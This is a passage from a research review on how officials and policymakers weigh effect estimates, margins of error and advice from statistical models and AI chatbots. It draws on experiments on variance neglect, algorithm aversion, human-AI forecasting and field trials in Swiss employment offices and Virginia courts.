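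*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) found that people who are unsure which decision is best respond too weakly to the probabilities they are given and tend towards a middle option. An official who doesn't know what to do with a standard error might choose a middle option for the same reason.

### What the parameter λ measures

Vivalt and Coville describe how people misuse an estimate's variance by adding a term, λ, to the formula for the weight:

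k = prior variance / (prior variance + estimate variance + λ)

λ is zero for a Bayesian and negative for someone who treats an estimate as more precise than it is and so shifts her beliefs too far towards it. The median λ was −0.99 across policymakers, practitioners and researchers together, and −0.89 among policymakers alone, so the typical participant relied too much on the evidence she saw.

This is different from neglecting variance, as the training course shows. The official's prior has a variance of 4, and the two estimates have standard errors of 4 and 1:

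| Reader | λ, noisy estimate | Weight, noisy estimate | λ, precise estimate | Weight, precise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reader with a constant λ of −1 | −1 | 0.21 | −1 | 1.00 |
| Halfway reader | −12 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.50 |

A reader with a constant λ of −1 distinguishes between the two estimates even more sharply than a Bayesian does. The halfway reader, who ignores precision, has a large negative λ for one estimate and a positive λ for the other. The median of −0.99 is therefore evidence of over-reliance in general. Evidence for variance neglect has to come from comparing people who saw wide intervals with people who saw narrow ones, and that comparison gave mixed results.

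Vivalt and Coville measure optimism by estimating how many points people mentally add to each result. The median was 0.52 points for policymakers, 0.22 for practitioners and 0.18 for researchers. These differences were not statistically significant, nor were the differences in λ once Vivalt and Coville accounted for how certain people had been beforehand. But the survey included only about 84 policymakers, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

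To see what the biases might do together, Vivalt and Coville simulated someone with the median values reading six studies of cash transfers, a typical number for a topic in development economics. She would expect an effect of 4.5 points, almost 10 per cent more than the 4.1 points a Bayesian would expect from the same studies. Her 95 per cent credible interval, the range in which she is 95 per cent sure the effect lies, would be 2.2 points wide, 31 per cent narrower than the Bayesian's 3.2.

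Vivalt and Coville's paper appeared in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2023, and Vivalt (2025) gives the same two percentages in a set of slides, *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline*. Both percentages come from a simulation based on noisy individual answers, and Vivalt and Coville warn against relying on them too heavily. The extra 0.4 points would change a funding decision only if the break-even point lay between 4.1 and 4.5. The overconfidence could do more damage over time, since someone who is already too sure will learn too little from the next study.

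### Dividing money between programmes

Another part of the survey suggests that officials do notice wide margins of error. In it, 308 participants divided a small sum among cash transfers, school meals and further research, and the researchers promised to carry out one participant's choice. This time the results they saw came from real studies. Participants who saw estimates for cash transfers that were 1 point higher gave cash transfers 7.1 percentage points more of the money. Those who saw margins of error of 5 points instead of 2 gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 percentage points more.

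Moving money from a programme with uncertain effects into research is sensible, and Manski feared that officials who take estimates as certain would see no reason to do it. The participants may still have moved too little, but nobody knows how much they should have moved, because that depends on what else they cared about and how useful they expected the research to be.

In a later experiment, 156 policy professionals chose between programmes with different estimated effects and intervals. According to Vivalt's slides, they would on average accept an estimated effect 3.7 points smaller to get an interval of ±1 point instead of ±10. Practitioners would give up 5.1 points and policymakers only 1.2. The policymakers' figure was not significantly different from zero, and the difference between the groups could also be due to chance. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt,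 Coville and Kc) reports that policymakers would give up 5.0 points for a local expert's recommendation.

On average, the policymakers in this experiment placed little value on an interval one tenth as wide. That is compatible with good judgement, because precision should count in a programme's favour only when the estimate is good. The estimated effects in the experiment were 0, 5 and 10 points. Suppose an official's prior is 4 points with a standard deviation of 2. After an estimate of 10, she should expect an effect of 9.6 points if the interval is narrow and 4.8 if it is wide. After an estimate of 0, she should expect 0.2 points if it is narrow and 3.5 if it is wide, so the programme with the wide interval is the better bet. Averaged over the three estimates, the narrow interval raises her expected effect by only 0.8 points.

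### Local officials choosing between programmes

The same problem affects the largest survey of how officials read evidence. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports an experiment by the People Lab, a research group at Harvard, with 1,713 American city and county employees in November 2025. Participants imagined working for a fictional city that wanted to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Four times, they saw a table comparing two invented programmes on 15 attributes and said which, if either, they would recommend.

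This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary every attribute at random and can therefore measure how much each one affects people's choices. The main results were:

| Difference in the programme's description | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| A large effect instead of no effect | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | +8.9 points |
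| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 points |
| A statistically significant instead of an insignificant result | +4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants in the study instead of 20 | +3.2 points |
| A randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 points (not significant) |

Focus group participants can describe their experience of a programme, but their accounts can't show what would have happened to them without it. Officials should therefore trust an effect estimate from a randomised experiment far more than these accounts.

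Officials may have considered whether a result came from a randomised experiment, despite the low figures at the bottom of the table. The invented results included programmes that had no effect and programmes that did harm. A careful official should be more willing to recommend a programme if a randomised experiment found a large benefit, and less willing if it found harm. These responses could cancel out and leave an average close to zero.

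A better test is whether a large effect counts for more when a better method produced it. In Spohn and colleagues' study, a large effect improved a programme's chances by about the same amount whether it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. They report that its influence didn't depend on any other attribute either, which would include sample size. This is much stronger evidence than the 2.2 or 3.2 points that officials overlook the quality of an estimate.

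Nakajima (2021) found something similar in an experiment with American education officials, who had no preference between experimental and observational studies. They did prefer larger studies, so officials may find sample size easier to judge than method.

Spohn and colleagues emailed 227,721 local government employees, and only 0.7 per cent took part. About three quarters of the respondents were front-line staff or lower-level managers, and 72 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The respondents may be unusually interested in evidence, in which case their colleagues might pay even less attention to method. The choices were also hypothetical, and respondents didn't have to defend them to a finance department that might ask about the sample size.

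Real spending may follow evidence much less closely than these choices do. VoxDev, a website about development economics, reports that the researcher Michelle Rao found no overall relationship between what evaluations find and what governments then spend. The 28-point difference shows what officials notice in a table, but it may be a poor guide to how governments set their budgets.

### When a large effect makes a study look better

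Spohn and colleagues also asked participants to rate the evidence. Participants rated studies with large effects 0.33 standard deviations higher on internal validity (how well founded a study's conclusions are) than otherwise identical studies with no effect. They also rated the results 0.17 standard deviations more likely to hold elsewhere.

The researchers call this a halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves people's opinion of the others. A reader influenced by it treats a large effect as a reason both to fund the programme and to believe the study. The winner's curse makes this especially risky, because an estimate chosen for being the highest is probably too high.

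Judging a study by its result can be reasonable. An official with good reason to think that free lawyers prevent evictions could fairly suspect that a study finding no effect was badly run. The People Lab didn't measure what participants expected beforehand, so some of the halo effect may be sound inference. Prior expectations are a weaker justification for judging external validity by the result, because a large effect in one city doesn't make another city more similar to it.

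### Precise averages and unpredictable people

An official can also misread a precise estimate as a prediction about individuals. A confidence interval describes how precisely a study has measured an average, not how much outcomes vary from person to person. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments in which participants answered questions about the size and importance of findings. Some saw only the precision of the average, some saw only the variation between people, and some saw both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the usual emphasis on precision can cause sizeable misperceptions, and that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

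Suppose a training course raises annual earnings by $1,000 on average, in a trial with 20,000 people in each group. If earnings have a standard deviation of $10,000, the standard error is $100 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about $800 to $1,200. On a chart of the two averages, the groups look separate. But if earnings follow a bell curve and we pick one trainee and one non-trainee at random, the trainee earns more only about 53 per cent of the time.

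A minister deciding whether the course is worth $600 a head needs to know the average effect, which the trial has measured well. An adviser who tells a jobseeker that the course will raise her pay has misunderstood the same result, because the effect on her may differ from the average. Machine learning could encourage this mistake, because very large datasets narrow the interval around the average without reducing the variation between people. An estimate for "women under 30 with no qualifications" also sounds more personal than an average for everyone, although effects within that group may still vary widely.

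### Officials who learned that an incentive had failed

The evidence so far suggests that officials like large effects and discount bad news. In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) found that clear bad news can still change their minds. Many American states pay a small sum into a college savings account when a family opens one. With the Illinois State Treasurer's Office, they emailed 7,500 residents and offered them nothing, $10, $50 or $100 to open an account. Only four people opened one, including one who had been offered nothing. A later trial with 150,000 people produced 21 accounts.

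Before a conference of state treasurers' staff in May 2024, 143 officials guessed the results of the first trial, with a chance to win a $25 voucher for accuracy. On average, they expected 5 per cent of people offered no incentive to open an account. The true figure was one person in 1,875, or about 0.05 per cent. The researchers then showed half the officials the results and asked everyone to forecast the larger trial. On average, officials who had not seen the results expected the most successful incentive to raise the sign-up rate by 19.5 percentage points, while those who had seen them expected 1.1 points.

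The officials had given the trial a weight of about 0.95, which was close to correct because, with so many people and so few sign-ups, the chance error was only about a tenth of a point. Strong asymmetric optimism should have made them give it less weight, but it didn't. However, the evidence was much clearer than in Vivalt and Coville's survey. These officials saw plain counts of people that were far from their guesses, while the World Bank participants saw results half a point from theirs.

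The officials were slower to generalise from the results. When the survey later asked how well such incentives work in their own state, those who had seen the results were only somewhat more likely to say "ineffective", and the difference was at best marginally significant. Officials whose organisations used the incentives were less likely to call them ineffective. They may have been defending their own programmes, but their caution could also be justified, since a mass email to people who may not have children is a poor test of what would persuade parents.

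As well as changing officials' beliefs, the disappointing result changed how they divided a hypothetical budget of $100,000. They gave about 6 percentage points less to expanding the incentive and 8 points less to repeating the trial, and about 10 points more to testing something else.

Briscese and List also argue that disappointing results make officials less interested in experiments. Officials who had seen the results rated their interest in a meeting about joint research at 60 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and only 4 per cent of them clicked on links about trials, compared with 11 per cent. Both differences were only marginally significant, and the officials' survey had no analysis plan registered in advance. The extra money for new trials is evidence against the argument.

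### From study results to a model's estimate

If officials give a large effect from a focus group as much credit as one from a randomised experiment, they might give the same credit to an estimated effect of 8 from a causal forest or a chatbot. The online workers neglected variance, which supports this inference because it suggests a general difficulty with uncertain numbers. None of these experiments tested the inference, and it could be wrong for several reasons.

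Officials may treat a model as a different kind of source. The method made little difference in the People Lab's tables, so the words "estimated by an AI model" might not make much difference either. But every method in those tables involved people who had taken part in the programme, and an official might not accept a forecast for a course that nobody has taken.

Model estimates can also differ in precision far more than Vivalt and Coville's invented results did. A causal forest may have thousands of records for one group of jobseekers and forty for another. Ignoring the resulting difference in precision would be a more serious mistake than ignoring the difference between margins of error of ±2 and ±3 points, but it would also be easier to spot.

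Vivalt and Coville set aside the question of whether a result applies somewhere new by telling participants that the studies were replications. Vivalt notes in *Variance neglect* that people might also neglect the variation between studies. This variation could be the larger source of error when a language model predicts the effect of one course from text about others, and the experiment did not test how officials would handle it.

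Finally, neglecting a stated margin of error does less harm when the margin is wrong. The earlier causal forest's standard error of 1 left out a further error of 3, so the official should have expected 3.7 points. If she takes the standard error at face value, she will expect 6.8, while the halfway reader will expect 5. Both will wrongly fund a course that needs 4 points to break even, but his estimate is closer to 3.7. An experiment that used the printed standard error as its benchmark would still classify only the halfway reader as biased.

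## When decision makers ignore model estimates

An official can also give a model's estimate too little weight. If she distrusts computers, even the precise estimate of 8 points might raise her own estimate only from 2 to 3, and she will turn down a course she should fund. Discounting an estimate because it comes from an algorithm is called algorithm aversion. The term doesn't apply to someone who ignores a model with a poor record or who ignores everybody's advice.

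### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. Some began with 15 practice students and saw the true results next to the model's forecasts, their own forecasts or both, while others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for the next ten students. Like risk scores, these forecasts predicted outcomes and did not estimate the effect of a policy.

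The model did better in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's for the students, and 90 to 97 per cent more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. In three of the four experiments that tested this, even those who had seen the model beat the human were significantly less likely to bet on it. Rejecting the model cost people money. In the first experiment, its forecasts would have earned an average bonus of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own forecasts.

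People who expect near-perfect forecasts should lose some confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes, but that doesn't justify preferring a human forecaster who makes bigger ones. Seeing the model's mistakes reduced confidence in the model in all four experiments, while seeing the human's mistakes significantly reduced confidence in the human in only one. People's attachment to their own judgement can't fully explain this difference, because in one experiment the human forecaster was a stranger.

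Officials seldom see an effect estimate proved wrong, so they may have few occasions to lose confidence in this way, but a published record of a model's errors could provide one. An official who learns that Vivalt's newest model had a median error of 2.6 points might stop using it, even if her own guesses miss by more. Publishing human errors alongside the model's might not prevent this, since participants who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three later experiments in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

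### The same advice under two labels

People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer its advice to a person's. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) names this preference and reports an experiment in which 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guesses after seeing the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the figure and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to the algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other participants. Researchers who predicted the outcome of a similar experiment expected the opposite.

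The two sets of results are compatible because, as Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. Preferences also depend on whose estimate the algorithm's is compared with. In another of Logg's experiments, 88 per cent of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm split about equally, and that many, though far from all, moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it.

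People can show algorithm appreciation without over-relying on algorithms. Participants preferred the algorithm to other people but still seem to have relied on it too little. The average of hundreds of guesses usually has a much smaller error than one person's guess, so the advice about the man's weight deserved a weighting far above 0.45.

Logg and colleagues also compared 70 American national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a man's weight and estimated the probability of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the events came from a forecasting tournament. The online workers relied more on the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals relied little on the advice whether or not it had that label, so they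 seem to have been averse to advice in general.

According to Logg and colleagues, this made the professionals less accurate than the online workers who saw the algorithm's advice. However, the accuracy test used only three events, one of which happened even though the advice gave it a 12 per cent probability. Under their scoring rule, where lower is better, following the advice exactly would have scored 0.68, while answering "50 per cent" to all three questions would have scored 0.50. The experiment is good evidence that these officials discounted advice, but weak evidence of how much doing so usually reduces accuracy.

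### Right on average and wrong each time

The halfway reader relies too much on the noisy estimate and too little on the precise one, but the average weight he gives them is exactly right. Researchers who reported only that average would conclude that he relied on models as much as he should. Real officials could make the same errors for other reasons, such as trusting a chatbot's estimate because it comes in a fluent paragraph and dismissing a causal forest's because it comes in a table.

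Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements and found that people sometimes rejected correct AI advice and sometimes followed wrong advice. The tasks were yes-or-no judgements that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. None involved estimating the effect of a policy. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, the person adopted its advice in only 34 per cent of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right, the person kept that answer in 80 per cent of cases.

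In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with people and was right, and in about 13 it disagreed and was wrong. People accepted 34 per cent of the correct advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice. They therefore rejected correct advice about 14 times and accepted wrong advice about 3 times, an imbalance that also appeared, less clearly, among the West Point cadets. That made about 17 errors, compared with 13 if they had always accepted the AI's advice. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not enough to make up for their reluctance to change their minds.

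### What officials fall back on

The cost of ignoring a model depends on what the official uses instead, which may be an expert's opinion. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists had predicted the results of experiments. In three of them, the scientists predicted the effects of nudges, which are small changes such as a reminder or a reworded message. These are treatment effects, unlike the outcomes in the experiments above. Bowen compared the scientists with a rule that predicted no effect for every nudge:

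| What the scientists predicted | Average forecast | Average result | Squared error, scientists | Squared error, "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of 53 nudges on exercise | 2.5 extra gym visits a week | 1 extra visit every six weeks | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Effects of 22 text-message treatments on flu vaccination | 4.5 extra people per 100 | 2.1 extra people per 100 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Effects found in 126 trials by two American "nudge units" | 4.98 points | 1.61 points | 54.59 | 7.48 |

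The rule was significantly more accurate in all three. In the other two studies, economists would have done at least as well by drawing straight lines between results they already knew, and psychologists judging which published findings would replicate would have done better by answering "50 per cent" every time.

Averaging many experts' forecasts would remove much of the scatter but not their shared optimism. In the nudge-unit trials, the forecasts were on average 3.37 points too high. The square of that, 11.4, is by itself larger than the rule's total error of 7.48, and the same is true in the other two nudge studies. Even scientists who had run more than five such trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 points.

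If the training course needs an effect of 4 points to break even, an official who ignores a sound estimate of 2 and accepts an expert's guess of 5 will fund it by mistake. Bowen cites a study in which policymakers became less supportive of a carbon tax when a nudge was also on offer, and more supportive again when they learned how little the nudge would achieve. Overestimating one policy's effect can therefore weaken support for a better one.

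However, the "no effect" rule is a poor guide to decisions. Officials can't use it to choose the best nudge, and one who believed it would fund none of them, even though a text message that gets two more people in every hundred vaccinated may be well worth its tiny cost. Bowen's results are evidence against relying on unaided experts, but showing that a machine-learning estimate would be better requires comparing it with both the experts and the rule.

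### Asking a chatbot before making a forecast

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested whether people forecast experimental effects better with a chatbot. At the University of Auckland, 223 participants, mostly students, forecast 24 unpublished results on how people judge men and women who express anger at work. They could then revise their answers. Some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4, while others could search the internet but not use a chatbot.

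The median participant's average squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 squared standard deviations with the chatbot, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with internet searches. Only the improvement with the chatbot was statistically significant, but the difference between the two improvements was not, so the experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot helped more than internet searches did.

GPT-4 alone had a median error of 0.09, about the same as a group of 119 researchers. The participants could have done far better by copying its forecasts. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, they could have achieved the same improvement by moving less than a tenth of the way towards its forecasts, and moving about three quarters of the way would have been best. This calculation is rough because some participants may never have asked the chatbot for a number. Not asking has the same result as ignoring the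 answer, but a ministry could fix it more easily by putting the forecast in the briefing.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) asked 991 online participants to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December 2023. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to forecast carefully. Another could consult the same model, made deliberately worse by instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

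Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, one careful and one overconfident, reduced forecasting errors by 24 to 28 per cent compared with the control group, with no significant difference between them. But one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the comparison. Without it, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41 per cent and the overconfident one by 29 per cent.

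Inaccurate advice can help people who have very little idea of the answer. The overconfident assistant's forecast, when asked directly how many commercial flights would operate on a given day, was 46 per cent too high, yet its users' error was less than a tenth of the control group's. Its direct forecast for migration was nearly six times the true number, and its users hardly did better than the control group. A rough figure is less useful to an official who already expects the training course to have an effect between 0 and 4 points, and a wildly wrong one could do more damage to that official's estimate.

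The experiment also doesn't show that overconfident advice is harmless. Schoenegger and colleagues scored how close each forecast was to the outcome, not how sure the forecaster felt. An assistant could improve an official's best guess and still make her too certain to pay for a trial. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't isolate why people became more accurate.

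Both experiments used models from 2023. Advice from a better model deserves more weight, so if people keep moving the same distance towards it, they will under-rely on it more than before. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes a later study of 78 people in 26 teams, 14 of which had access to a language model. It distinguishes "Automators", who adopted the model's answer with little reasoning, "Validators", who used it to check a guess, and "Cyborgs", who worked through the problem with it. People chose their own style, so any difference in accuracy between the groups could be due to differences between the people rather than the styles.

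Advice that helps each person may also harm a group, according to earlier work cited in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026). If ten officials consult the same chatbot, they may all make the same error, and averaging their views won't remove it. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent evidence of it.

### When people and AI do worse together

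*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did alone and together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Most of the tasks were decisions between fixed options, and the results varied greatly between experiments.

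Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One study they cite found both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
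| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, officials who are no better at estimating policy effects than the behavioural scientists may also be poor at judging when to trust a model. They may be least able to spot a bad estimate on the subjects where they most need a model's help.

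Comparing combinations of people and AI with whichever did better alone is somewhat biased against the combinations. The better performer in an experiment may have been partly lucky, so the winner's curse raises the standard that the combination has to meet. This matters most when people and AI perform about equally well, and it probably explains little of the loss where the AI was far ahead. A ministry also can't simply use the better of the two, because without feedback on effect estimates it may not know which one is better.

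The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and obtained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The agents may have missed studies or copied numbers wrongly, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the new studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, so the similar results don't just reflect the same data.

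### What Italian policymakers say they want

There is much less evidence on officials. In *GenAI*, Burlacu reports a choice experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers compared ways of producing a summary of the research on a policy. The writer could be an expert, an AI model, or an AI model whose work an expert then reviewed. The options also differed in cost and delivery time. Policymakers strongly disliked summaries produced entirely by AI, even after Burlacu accounted for the savings in money and time. They most preferred AI summaries reviewed by an expert.

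A policymaker who doesn't know how accurate an AI summary is has good reason to want somebody to check it, so wanting a check isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. Burlacu told some participants that the model was general-purpose and others that it had been specifically validated for summarising evidence. The second description significantly increased acceptance of AI. Policymakers who care about accuracy should be more willing to accept a validated model, although the experiment can't show whether participants' acceptance increased enough.

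The survey also measured what policymakers say they would choose, which may differ from what they use. Choosing the reviewed summary in a survey takes no extra time, but an official whose minister wants an answer by noon may ask a chatbot and skip the review. Officials can also ignore a tool they have been given, as Swiss caseworkers largely did with predictions about jobseekers. The survey covered summaries of many studies, not forecasts for untested courses.

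### Whether expert review would correct the model

An expert who reviews a model's work may remove errors, but she may also miss some or introduce new ones. She may anchor on the model's number, as the pathologists seem to have done, or overlook an important trial that the summary leaves out. If she shares the optimism of Bowen's behavioural scientists, she could raise an accurate estimate of 2 points to 5, and her approval would make the wrong figure more persuasive.

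Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that review is most useful where reviewers are better at the task than the model. An economist who knows how a trial recruited its participants could well notice that a summary treats volunteers as typical jobseekers. But she may be no better than the model at guessing the effect of an untested course, so it would make sense to ask her to check the evidence and change the estimate only if she finds a specific mistake.

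The information shown to reviewers also affects how well they use help from an AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of giving human raters this help, and most didn't make them more accurate. Showing raters the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected did improve their accuracy, because it was best at helping them rely on the AI when they should. This suggests that summaries linking each claim to its source could help reviewers. A direct forecast from a language model may give them much less to check.

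### A trial with officials in Sri Lanka

A randomised trial in Sri Lanka will test what happens when officials can use an AI evidence tool in their own work (de Silva, 2026, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, registered in May 2026). About 60 mid-level and senior officials who draft or review policy documents will take part, and half will get access to the tool. The tool answers questions using a library of government documents and evaluation reports, and cites its sources so that users can check them. The trial has no results yet, because the officials were due to have access from September 2026 to September 2027.

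The main outcomes are officials' attitudes to evidence and to AI, measured by a 28-item questionnaire, and their answers to a single survey question about what they do in practice. The researchers will also examine how the officials' policy documents use evidence, which is closer to actual behaviour. With 30 people in each group, the trial is likely to detect only large effects, of about 0.73 standard deviations or more. If the tool improved attitudes by 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would miss the improvement about two times in three.

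Even a clear increase in the use of evidence would not show whether officials were using it well. An official might cite more evaluations because the tool has found good ones, or because they are copying its summaries without reading them. To distinguish better use of research from over-reliance on the tool, the researchers would have to include some answers that they know are wrong.

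## Evidence from courts, child protection and employment services

In a 2005 trial, Switzerland gave some employment caseworkers a model's estimates of how well each available programme would work for each of their jobseekers. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports that the caseworkers largely ignored the estimates. Most other field studies concern risk scores, which predict an outcome rather than the effect of a decision, and in several of those studies officials did respond to the scores.

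### Swiss caseworkers and predictions for each programme

Swiss caseworkers decide which programme, if any, a jobseeker has to attend, and a jobseeker who refuses can lose benefits. Evaluations had found that many programmes did little good or even some harm, so the government wanted to send people only to those that would help them. Researchers fitted a statistical model to the records of 460,442 people who registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. The model predicted how many of the next 12 months each current jobseeker would spend in stable employment, meaning a job that lasted at least three months, if she started each kind of programme now.

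The paper gives the predictions for one jobseeker. Subtracting the figure for "no programme" from each of the others gives the programme's estimated effect:

| Option | Predicted months in stable work | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 | – |
| Computer skills training | 6.1 | −0.6 |
| Further training in her occupation | 5.7 | −1.0 |
| Language training | 4.1 | −2.6 |
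| Employment programme | 3.0 | −3.7 |
| Job search and personality courses | 2.7 | −4.0 |

A risk score would have given the caseworker only the first row.

The software also showed how precise the comparison was. Green marked a set of options that was likely to include the best one, and red marked the worst. For this jobseeker, the green options were computer training and no programme at all. For some people, every option was green, meaning the data gave little reason to prefer one over another.

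In each of 21 employment offices, the researchers randomly gave about half of the regular caseworkers access to the predictions, so that 146 caseworkers had access and 137 did not. Those with access had a one-hour introduction and could look up the predictions for any of their clients online, but they could still choose any programme. The researchers had excluded caseworkers who said beforehand that they did not want to take part, so the most reluctant were missing from both groups.

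Even so, 21 caseworkers never looked at a prediction, and the group as a whole looked up predictions for only 37 per cent of their jobseekers. Caseworkers in Geneva looked up almost none, so the main results exclude Geneva.

The researchers also calculated predictions for jobseekers in the comparison group but showed these predictions to no one, so that they could measure how often caseworkers would choose the recommended option anyway. In each group, the caseworker's choice within 90 days matched the top prediction for 12 per cent of jobseekers and was one of the green options for 29 per cent.

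The experiment found no evidence that caseworkers followed the predictions they looked at. Caseworkers with access looked up the predictions for 37 per cent of their clients. If seeing a prediction had made them 10 percentage points more likely to choose the top option, the match rate in their group would have been about 3.7 points higher. The estimated effect of looking was zero for people already unemployed when the experiment began, and slightly negative but not significant for those who registered later. Since the choice of programmes did not change, the researchers unsurprisingly found no clear effect on employment.

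### Whether the caseworkers were wrong to ignore the model

Caseworkers in the experiment gave the estimates almost no weight. Too few people followed the predictions to show whether following them would have helped, so it is unclear whether caseworkers should have given them more weight.

In Bern, which supplied about half of the jobseekers, the software ranked a programme first for about 90 per cent of people, while caseworkers assigned no programme to 65 per cent. The caseworkers' choices matched the software's in 10 per cent of cases. Unrelated choices would have matched in about 9.5 per cent, given how often the software recommended each option and how often caseworkers chose it. Either the model or the caseworkers must have been poor at finding the programme that would do most for employment, or the caseworkers had another aim.

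There is some evidence for both explanations. Earlier Swiss research had found that caseworkers did no better than a random draw at choosing programmes that raised employment. But in a survey about their main goal for low-skilled clients, about 40 per cent of caseworkers chose improving the client's personal situation, 35 per cent chose lasting work and 25 per cent chose rapid work. The model predicted months of stable work in the next year and took no account of what a programme cost. A caseworker who sent an isolated client to a course to be around other people might have accepted the model's estimate but had a different aim.

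Behncke and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Caseworkers may have been overconfident in their own experience, which is hard to correct because they often don't learn what happens to clients who leave the employment office. They may also have feared that a successful pilot would lead to a national system that took decisions away from them. Canada abandoned a similar system before using it in the field, partly because staff thought it threatened their jobs.

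The researchers also randomly varied the statistical confidence level behind the green and red markings, which did not seem to affect behaviour. This is only weak evidence of variance neglect, because caseworkers who ignore the predictions will also ignore how precise they are.

In the United States, the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system automatically refers people who claim unemployment benefit to services, instead of leaving the decision to caseworkers. It ranks claimants by their risk of using up their entitlement and refers those at highest risk first until the places run out. The ranking doesn't estimate how much the services would help each person. A randomised evaluation in Kentucky found that referral shortened the time people spent on benefits by 2.2 weeks, but this doesn't show that ranking them by risk was better than choosing them in some other way.

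### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's judges responded much more to a risk score than the Swiss caseworkers did to effect estimates. In the early 2000s, the state's sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies began to include a score that predicts reoffending. The guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a punishment other than jail or prison, for defendants who scored below a cutoff, but judges could still sentence them as they wished.

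Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff must come from the recommendation. Defendants just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. A ministry could create a similar jump by labelling courses "cost-effective" only if their estimated effect was above 4 points. The label would then separate a course at 4.1 from one at 3.9, a difference too small for any trial to detect.

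The researchers then compared defendants who were eligible for risk assessment with those who weren't, before and after Virginia introduced it, to see whether the score had changed sentencing overall. Sentences rose for defendants with high scores and fell for those with low ones, but total incarceration stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges imprison the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

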